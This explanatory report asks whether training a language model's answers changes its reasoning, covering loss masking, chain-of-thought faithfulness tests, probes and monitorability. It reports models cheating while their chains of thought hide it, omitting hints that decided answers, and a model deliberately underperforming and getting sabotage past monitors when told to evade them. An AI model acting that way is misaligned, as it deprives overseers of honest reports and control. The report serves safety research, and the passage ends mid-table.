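# Does changing what a language model says change how it reasons?

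## What is trained when a model's words are trained?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and continues it. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Then they train it further on answers, either by giving it good responses to imitate or by scoring its own responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Almost all of this later training works on words. But a developer who trains a model to answer safely or honestly usually hopes to change whatever produces the words as well. Whether the training does so depends on what one means by the model's reasoning and on which words were trained.

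### From a question to a final answer

A model works in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and writes them one at a time. When a user asks what 36 + 59 is, software splits the question into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, so that information about the 36 and the 59 can be combined at one position, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position.

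Activations are the numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token. Hidden computation is the processing done with these numbers, whether or not any of it appears in the text. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the network runs again with that token added to the text. Training affects activations indirectly, by changing the weights, which are the stored numbers that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. The same weights are used for every token of every conversation.

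A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Given 36 + 59, it might write "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9." This text is its chain of thought, and the final answer that follows, 95, is the text meant for the user. The network writes both in the same way and with the same weights. The chain of thought helps because a network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. Once it has written an intermediate result, later passes can use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI laboratories, adds that thinking out loud moves a larger share of the relevant computation into natural language, where people can read it.

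Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing out any steps. They built a second, more readable network that approximates the model and traced which of its components fed into which others. One path estimated the total at about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating people's descriptions, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

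That account came after the answer, so it is not strictly a chain of thought. The method also gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. But chains of thought can be wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its activations. When it worked on the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Faithfulness is the usual word for how closely a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer.

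### Training on tokens

Training requires a score that a computer can calculate from the model's output. This score, called the training objective, is a single number that the training procedure lowers or raises by making many small changes to the model's weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. For each example the procedure calculates

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_i m_i \log p_i$$

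where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ of the example, given all the tokens before it. The $m_i$ is a switch, 1 for a token that counts and 0 for one that does not, and $M$ is the number of tokens that count. If the example ends in 95 and the model gives that token a probability of 0.25, the token adds 1.39 to the sum; at a probability of 0.8 it adds 0.22. Training moves the weights in whatever direction brings $L$ down.

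Setting a token's switch to 0 is called loss masking. The token drops out of the objective, but the model still reads it. Developers commonly mask the user's question because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the model should learn to write responses, not to predict what users will ask. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) warns that this convention can make a model worse at unfamiliar prompts and overfit it to common patterns of response. Developers can also mask part of the response. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) leaves wrong responses in the text that the model reads, masks them, and trains only on the verdict "No" that follows. A developer can likewise mask the chain of thought and train only on the final answer, but this training can still change the chain of thought because the same weights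 produce both.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying examples. A rule or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For 36 + 59, the rule could check only whether the answer is 95. Developers use this method to train reasoning in particular. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions reinforcement learning that draws on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. A rule that checks only the answer ignores the chain of thought, but the update usually also changes the probability of the tokens that led up to the answer.

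In output-level training, the target or reward depends only on the final answer, and both methods can take this form. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) likens it to learning mathematics from a master's finished proofs alone. It can greatly handicap a small model. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on school arithmetic problems in several ways. The model scored 60.20% when trained to write the steps and 32.98% when trained on answers alone. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) points to the reason, which is that a model that is allowed to produce only the answer has to carry out every step internally.

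In the Llama experiment, training on the written steps seems to have taught the model something that training on answers did not. With extra internal steps that had no words and were still trained only through the answer, the model scored just 33.81%, which suggests that written steps don't help merely by giving the network more passes to compute with. But training on written steps doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In a simplified mathematical setting, *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) shows that when the model has little context to work from, longer training chains can at first worsen its performance on long problems.

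### Three things that "reasoning" can mean

The written chain of thought is the easiest kind of reasoning to inspect, and the easiest to train, because it consists of tokens.

A model can do hidden computation while it writes out its reasoning or without writing any, and the newest models do a good deal of it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve with no written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests by 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got past about 6 minutes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had already argued in September that Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

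A model also brings standing dispositions and knowledge to new cases, such as the facts it can recall, its readiness to decline a request, and whether it cheats when a test allows it. These are stored in the weights and can be observed only across many different inputs. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* offers evidence on where some of them come from. The company's researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, applied supervised fine-tuning, and compared the results with the finished products. The fine-tuned and finished models scored very similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at a coding task. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had therefore determined most of what the tests measured before reinforcement learning began. The researchers limit this claim to Gemini, and one commenter objected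 that the result may only show that Google's reinforcement learning for safety is poor.

Training can change what a model tends to answer while leaving at least some of its knowledge in place. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose Chinese developers had trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. When a user asks about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the Qwen3 models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods, but the same models occasionally answer correctly.

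The same split can arise by accident. To teach a model to admit ignorance, developers find questions it tends to get wrong and replace the target answers with "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that models trained this way also decline many questions they could have answered. It attributes this to two conflicts in the training data. Questions with similar activations get opposite targets, and the target for a question stays "I don't know" even if the model learns the answer during training. Asking again can show whether a model declined a question it could answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) asked models the refused questions again with an instruction always to answer, and most models then rarely refused. A correct answer the second time suggests that the model already knew it.

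Knowledge does not always appear so intact after training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models in two stages, to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions beyond their knowledge, and varied the order. General ability and correct answers dropped substantially when the training on harmful requests came first, but held up when it came second. The models may still have retained the facts, since the paper attributes the drop to safety training suppressing responses across the board.

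### Four signs that training has reached the reasoning

A changed chain of thought is the most visible sign that training has changed how a model reasons, but it can mislead. A small training run at Google, outside its production models, put pressure on the chain of thought itself. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Words related to cheating became 61% rarer, while solutions that showed signs of cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have thought the model was becoming more honest, when its disposition to cheat had, if anything, grown stronger.

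Changes in a model's activations are more direct evidence about its reasoning than changes in its words. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that even training on a narrow set of examples leaves traces that researchers can read by comparing activations before and after. But nearly any change to the weights will alter some activations, so a difference alone is weak evidence about reasoning. It might reflect only the topic of the training data. To find out whether the altered activations affect the answer, researchers have to intervene on them. Lindsey and colleagues used this kind of intervention when they asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They replaced the activations that represent Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Such a test shows that the model uses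 an intermediate step. To show that training produced the step, researchers would have to run the test before and after training.

The most direct evidence of a model's dispositions is its behaviour in situations that its training did not cover. A model that has learned to be cautious in general should stay cautious when the wording of a request changes. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on data in which half the prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had learned to follow an instruction, and the paper sensibly advises developers to keep that instruction in place. If the caution had carried over, the result would have been harder to interpret, because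 a model can start writing "I don't know" in many of its answers without getting any better at judging what it knows, as the needless refusals above suggest.

Finally, the old behaviour may be hard to restore. If a little unrelated training brings it back, the original training probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it. Casademunt and colleagues found roughly this when they fine-tuned the censored models on general honesty examples unrelated to the censored topics. The models gave truthful answers more often, but neither this nor any other technique they tried eliminated the false ones. The models may lack the knowledge to answer the remaining questions truthfully, or they may have knowledge that nobody has yet found a way to bring out. Successful restoration is therefore much stronger evidence than failure, which shows only that the methods tried did not work.

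### Who depends on the answer

A company that offers a model to the public may rely on it to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. If refusal training changes only the model's tendency to refuse, the instructions remain in the model, and anyone who gets past the refusal can obtain them. The company then needs other safeguards, but it can't learn this from a test that only counts refusals.

People who read chains of thought face a different risk, which is that the chains may become harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models now commonly monitor AI agents by reviewing their actions, their chains of thought or both. They also find that many of the properties this oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected. In March 2026 OpenAI, which has a large stake in this practice, described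 its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, partly because reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in them.

The leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, whose *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that they prefer, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice". A developer who follows this advice will apply the training pressure to final answers instead, which protects the chain of thought only if pressure on the answers does not affect it too.

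## How can researchers tell what a model is reasoning?

To find out whether training on answers has changed the reasoning behind them, researchers have to measure that reasoning before and after. They can alter the question or the chain of thought and see whether the final answer changes, or they can examine the model's activations directly. Each of these methods can give misleading results, and their errors don't all go in the same direction.

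### Planting a hint

The hint test checks whether a chain of thought mentions something that changed the answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question twice, once without a cue and once with a cue that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. Suppose the model answers B without the cue and C with it. The cue probably caused the switch, but a model's answers are partly random, so the researcher also has to check how often the model switches from B to C when the question is repeated without the cue. If the chain of thought from the cued run gives reasons for C without mentioning the professor, the researcher counts it as unfaithful.

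*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the test well known. In one version, the right answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Such cues lowered accuracy on a set of 13 reasoning tasks by as much as 36 points, and the models' explanations systematically left out the cues. However, these models wrote out steps because they were prompted to, and were not reasoning models.

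Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

How often a model admits to using a hint depends on the hint as well as the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that faithfulness varies with where and how a cue about someone's preference reaches the model, so a single faithfulness percentage for a model means little without a description of the cue.

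In another 2026 result, recounted in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin combined the hint test with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. They used the probes to predict whether the model would use the hint. Probes applied before the model had written any of its chain of thought did about as well as a second language model that read the entire chain, and probes applied after the chain did better.

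### Cutting the chain short and adding mistakes

While the hint test examines what a chain of thought leaves out, other tests examine whether the chain affects the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a model with 175 billion weights write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four sentences did not change it.

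The results depended heavily on the task. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on grade-school science questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers replaced one sentence in a chain with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and checked the final answer. One problem asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Across the tasks, corrupting the chains ranked them in almost the same order as truncating them had.

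A chain can evidently change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. The chain changed answers most often on the algebra problems, where it also improved accuracy the most. A Chinese civil-service logic test had the next most changed answers, but there the chain raised accuracy by only about one point.

Both tests give ambiguous results. If the answer survives an inserted mistake, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the chain and corrected the mistake. If the answer changes, the model followed the text it was given, but it might have reached the original answer without any text. Lanham and colleagues treat each test as ruling out one way for a chain to be unfaithful, and they point out that reasoning produced after the conclusion can still be an accurate account of it.

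Researchers also tested whether the chain of thought helps only by allowing the model more computation. Replacing the chain with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it lowered accuracy only slightly, so in 2023 the benefit seemed to come from the content of the steps. They also found that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, probably because a model relies less on its written steps when it can manage without them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results may not describe current ones well.

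### Resampling from a fixed point

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, a single chain of thought is one of many that it could have written. Resampling makes use of this. The researcher fixes the opening of a chain, has the model continue from it many times, and counts the final answers. Then the researcher adds the next sentence to the fixed part and repeats the count. For a sentence $s_k$ and an answer $A$, the effect is

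$$\Delta_k = P(A \mid s_1,\dots,s_k) - P(A \mid s_1,\dots,s_{k-1})$$

where each $P$ is the share of continuations that end in $A$. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations end in C when the first three sentences are fixed, and 85 of 100 when the fourth is fixed too. Writing that fourth sentence, instead of whatever the model might have written in its place, raised the chance of C by 45 points.

This is a causal test because the researcher changes only the text. It also avoids a weakness of planted mistakes, which come from an outside editor, because the model itself wrote every sentence. The test can also separate training's effect on how a model begins its reasoning from its effect on what the model does with the text. If a newly trained model continues a chain that its untrained version began, any change in the answers must come from what the model does with the text, because the opening is the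 same.

Resampling takes a lot of computation, and with 100 continuations each share can easily be off by five percentage points or more. A sentence can also score near zero because the model would have made the same point two sentences later anyway. The easiest mistake is to conclude from a stable answer that the model didn't need its written reasoning. A competent model asked for 36 + 59 will reach 95 in every continuation, even from an empty chain, because the question settles the answer, but it may still have needed to write "carry 1" each time. Truncation can test whether it did, because the model has to answer without writing any more steps.

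*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a similar method that takes less computation. It estimates the importance of each step from the scores that the model gives to the possible answers, and it finds a sharp boundary after which the answer is settled. Stopping the model there saves computation. Text after the boundary has little effect on the answer, though it may still look like reasoning to a reader.

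### How a probe works

All of these tests examine only the text that goes into and comes out of the network, while probes examine its internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of probes to a burst of work between 2016 and 2019, when researchers checked whether they could extract information such as sentence length from a layer's activations.

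To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many texts, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and labels each record with the property of interest. The probe is often a logistic regression, which calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each of them, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. Only $w$ and $b$ change in training. The language model stays as it was. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier of this type for every layer, on 80% of its data, and tests it on the remaining 20%. One of its probes tries to recover which arithmetic operation each step of a school mathematics problem uses.

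Plain accuracy is a poor score for a probe when one label is much more common than the other. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions, a probe that always predicts "yes" is 90% accurate without distinguishing the "yes" cases from the "no" cases. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, which gives this probe 50%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with a high AUROC may still raise many false alarms when the property it detects is rare.

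A good score can also come from the probe rather than the model. Activations contain thousands of numbers, and a probe with thousands of weights can find accidental patterns in them. Researchers therefore train the same probe on shuffled or arbitrary labels. If it learns those about as well as the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the activations. A poor score needs a control too. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) planted an artificial answer signal in the activations, and their probe found it at a tenth of the full strength.

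Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the model's activations. A layer may encode the length of a sentence even when the task doesn't depend on it. To show that the model uses a property, researchers have to remove it from the activations, or push the activations along the probe's direction $w$, and see whether behaviour changes. The same is true for probes that predict whether a model will refuse a request. If a push doesn't change behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property. *ChainSearch* (2026) trained probes that predicted, well above chance and early in the chain, whether the final answer would be correct, but it warns that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering the model.

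### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If a probe can read the final answer before the chain of thought starts, the chain may justify a decision the model has already made. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small, non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible.

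The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the colon. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The probe's score for a new question is how closely the activations at the colon align with that direction. The researchers also ran their own versions of the tests above, replacing the chain of thought with dots or a misleading chain on 50 correctly answered questions per task. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models.

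| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Probe's AUROC before the chain | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |

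The probe ranked the answers to anachronism questions almost perfectly before the model wrote anything. It seems to have predicted the model's own answer and not just the correct one, because the model got about one question in eight wrong and a probe that tracked only the correct answer would have mispredicted those. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where the chain of thought helps most. Probes on the other four models were also weak there, scoring between 0.69 and 0.78. The model apparently works out more of the answer to such questions while it writes.

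In the last two columns, removing the chain on anachronisms changed almost no answers, but a misleading chain changed 70% of them. The model did not need the chain but followed it anyway, so a corruption test alone would have greatly overstated the chain's importance. On the sports questions, by contrast, the probe read the answer at 0.956, but removing the chain changed half the answers. Whatever the probe read there was not a decision the model would reliably keep without the chain.

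At every token after the prompt, Cox and colleagues then replaced the activations $x$ at one layer with $x + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Any large push can damage a model until it guesses, which flips about half the answers to yes-or-no questions, so they also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. Pushing along $w$ flipped more answers than the random pushes did in every case, and the gap was widest in the larger models.

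The written reasoning often changed to fit the answer the model was pushed toward. In one example, the model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. In other examples, the model stated the facts correctly but gave an answer that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. The researchers take the first pattern as a sign that the model could still reason, and the second as a sign that the model can reach an answer without relying on its written reasoning. But when an AI judge sorted a sample of 200 reasoning chains, the largest group, 108, had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, which looks more like damage to the model's reasoning than like either pattern.

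The experiment doesn't show where changing the activations has its effect. The researchers changed them at every token, including those where the model writes its answer, so they may have directly biased the choice between "yes" and "no". They acknowledge this and suggest changing the activations only before the answer begins.

A result in the appendix may be the most relevant to this report's question. The team repeated the work on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The probes for this model scored considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, and steering along the probes' directions flipped barely more answers than steering in random directions. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning leads reasoning models to make more of their decisions in the chain of thought. That would be good news for anyone who monitors chains of thought, but the evidence comes from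 one model and one steering method.

### Is the probe reading the answer or the next word?

Probes that read activations partway through a chain have another problem, because the model may be about to write the word the probe looks for. Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles in which the model weighs several named candidates. They trained two probes of the same design at the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, when it has not yet named the right one. They trained one to read the name about to appear and the other to read the final answer.

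For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for a probe that had only learned to avoid the right answer. The second was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. The gap was similar for a Llama model. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who trained only the usual answer probe and looked only at the last point might have concluded that the model had settled on its answer.

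The pattern reversed when the team tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, using general-knowledge questions and a different kind of probe. The final answer was then much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task, positions and probe had all changed at once, so nobody can yet say which change caused the reversal.

This objection is weaker against the work of Cox and colleagues, because the word after their colon would normally begin an explanation rather than give the answer. It matters more for any claim that a model commits to its answer at a particular step in the middle of a chain.

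### When a hint goes unmentioned

The hint test fails a chain of thought for omitting a hint that decided the model's answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A few sentences can't record everything that influenced a computation, and an account can be incomplete without being false. If the professor's remark led the model to look again at option C and find a sound reason for it, a chain that gives only that reason describes real reasoning but leaves out what prompted it. If instead the remark settled the answer and the model made up a reason afterwards, the chain is false, but the hint test gives it the same mark as the first.

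Resampling could help show whether a model's answer comes from its written reasons or directly from a hint in the question. A researcher can keep the written reasons, delete the hint, and let the model finish from there. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the written reasons were enough to produce it. If it returns to the answer it gives without the hint, the hint was influencing the answer in a way the written reasons didn't capture.

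The objection seems right about what "faithful" should mean, but it does little to help someone who reads chains of thought to find out what is influencing a model. At the rates Chen and colleagues reported, that reader would have missed the hint in about three out of four cases with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A more encouraging reply is that hints are unusually easy to leave out, because a model can follow a professor's suggestion without any working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes a model's tendency to write its reasoning down from its need to do so. It argues that on hard enough tasks the model has to write its reasoning down, because the network can compute only so much between one token and the next. The algebra problems in the truncation test and the logic questions in the probing study fit this argument. So does OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models became worse at controlling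 their chains of thought as they reasoned for longer.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra partly supports the argument with evidence from a much stronger model. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in ordinary-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

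Even so, a model only needs to write out steps that the task requires. It may have to write out how to get around a security check, but it can leave out its reason for doing so.

### Computation that is never written

How much a model has to write depends on how much it can compute before it writes. Researchers call how much a model can compute in a single step its depth.

Some experimental models write down hardly any of their reasoning and instead use latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that the network passes to itself and never turns into words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) trained probes on one such model, which had six latent tokens, as it worked on two-stage arithmetic problems. The probes could clearly read the result of the first stage in all six tokens. They mostly could not read the last number in the problem, which the model needed for the second stage,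 until after the latent tokens had ended. A probe can therefore recover intermediate steps that a model doesn't write down, if the researcher already knows which steps to look for.

Recurrent depth is a less drastic way to get more computation that the model doesn't write out. In an ordinary network, each layer processes a token once. Sify explains that a looped network passes activations through the same layers several times, which adds depth without adding weights. If a 40-layer network ran 20 of its layers three times, each token would go through 80 layers' worth of processing.

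On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report and wrote that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several safety experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

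OpenAI released Astra anyway on 3 September, initially to a limited set of organisations. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days. According to the safety overview published alongside it, Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The overview does not mention recurrent depth.

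It is uncertain whether the loops caused the decline. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to the models' growing intelligence, not to changes in architecture. Sebastian Raschka, an independent researcher, has also warned against assuming that looping is what hides Astra's reasoning. But research OpenAI published in November found that some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did better pretraining. Either or both could explain Astra's jump on the AI Security Institute's test of mathematics done without writing out the steps.

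For the methods described here, how much a model can work out between tokens matters more than why it can. The more it can work out this way, the fewer tasks require it to show its steps, and the more researchers will have to rely on probes and on interventions in the activations. OpenAI says Astra's results make it important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their chains of thought. According to Gizmodo, the company has also said that it will not accept a loss of monitoring past a certain limit, but has not explained how it would define that limit.

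## What happens to the chain of thought when only the answer is a training target?

To teach a reasoning model new answers without disturbing how it reasons, a developer can mask the chain of thought so that training neither rewards nor penalises anything written there. The chain of thought can still change, and in some experiments on answer-only data it disappears. A model that stops writing a chain of thought may still be able to reason, so researchers have to measure that ability separately from what the model writes.

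### Why a masked token can still change

Take a training example made up of the question 36 + 59, a chain of thought that includes "carry 1", and the final answer 95. The masked objective is the same as before, without the division by the number of tokens that count:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all of the model's weights and $t_j$ for token $j$. The switch $m_j$ is 0 for the question and the chain of thought and 1 for the final answer. The probability of "carry" has dropped out of the sum, but training on 95 still changes the weights that produce it.

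The size and direction of the change come from the gradient, which gives the rate at which $L$ rises or falls as each weight changes. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, take the gradient apart by imagining that the network has its own copy of the weights at every token, and then setting all the copies equal. With the mask added, their formula becomes

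$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_j m_j \sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on token $j$, $-\log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$, and $\theta_i$ is the copy of the weights at token $i$. Masking "carry" deletes the terms that come from predicting "carry". It leaves the terms in which "carry" is token $i$ and 95 is token $j$, because the attention layers read the activations at "carry" when the model predicts 95. Training on 95 therefore adjusts how the network processes "carry". Since there is really only one set of weights, the adjustment applies at every token.

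When supervised fine-tuning applies the loss only to the answer, the words of the chain of thought come from the training example, so the loss can only change what the network computes as it processes them. If the model later writes different chains itself, that is a side effect, and nothing in the objective corrects it.

A toy case puts numbers on the side effect. Suppose a model makes only two choices of word, one in its chain of thought and one in its final answer, and a single weight $w$ controls both. In each choice, the probability of the first option is

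$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}$$

With $w = 0$, both probabilities are 0.5. Only the answer contributes to the loss, and its target is the first option, so the loss is $-\log p$ and the gradient is $-(1-p) = -0.5$. One step of size 1 against the gradient moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5. This raises the probability of the right answer to about 0.62. The probability of the masked word in the chain rises to the same value, even though that word was not a target.

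If $w$ had entered the chain's choice with the opposite sign, that probability would have fallen to 0.38. With the original sign, if the example's chain contained the second option and that token also counted toward the loss, its gradient of +0.5 would cancel the answer's gradient and neither probability would change. Masking the chain would then remove the gradient that had kept the chain's probability from changing.

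A real network has billions of weights, and the weights behind its different word choices overlap only partly, so the toy case can't show how large the effect is. Wu and colleagues measured something related by training networks without the part of the gradient that runs from later tokens to earlier ones. In an artificial task, a network could do well only by calculating numbers several tokens before it needed them. Networks with the full gradient learned this almost perfectly, while networks without the backward part did little or no better than always guessing zero. On ordinary text, small models the size of GPT-2 hardly needed the backward part, but it mattered more in larger models, including one with 2.8 billion weights. None of these runs used a mask, so they show that answers can shape the processing of earlier tokens, but not how much masked training will alter a chain of thought.

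### Training on answers that have no chain of thought

Many of the datasets that organisations use to adapt a model contain only questions and responses, with no chains of thought to mask. A reasoning model normally writes its chain of thought inside a marked block. For these datasets, the developer's software can insert an empty block or leave the block out. Either way, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to begin its final answer where it used to begin reasoning.

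Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, tested what this does to four reasoning models with seven or eight billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on 2,674 chemistry questions, each paired with a response that put an explanation, followed by the solution, in the final answer. At regular intervals they tested each model on 256 new chemistry questions, 256 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and 256 programming problems.

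The main measure is the valid-reasoning rate, the share of responses whose chain of thought is complete, non-empty, and clearly separate from the final answer. A chain can pass this test and still be wrong or unfaithful. The table gives results at the end of training, averaged over two runs. For the missing chain, ordinary training used each model's default format, while masked training used an empty block that did not count towards the objective.

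| Model | Test | Valid chains before | Valid chains, ordinary training | Valid chains, masked training | Accuracy before | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 73.0% | 0.0% | 81.4% | 28.9% | 54.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 98.4% | 60.2% | 99.8% | 95.3% | 79.5% | 96.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 83.6% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 23.8% | 19.9% | 20.7% |
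| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 99.6% | 44.9% | 69.3% | 96.5% | 41.4% | 64.8% |
| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 57.4% | 0.2% | 61.7% | 32.4% | 54.5% | 41.8% |
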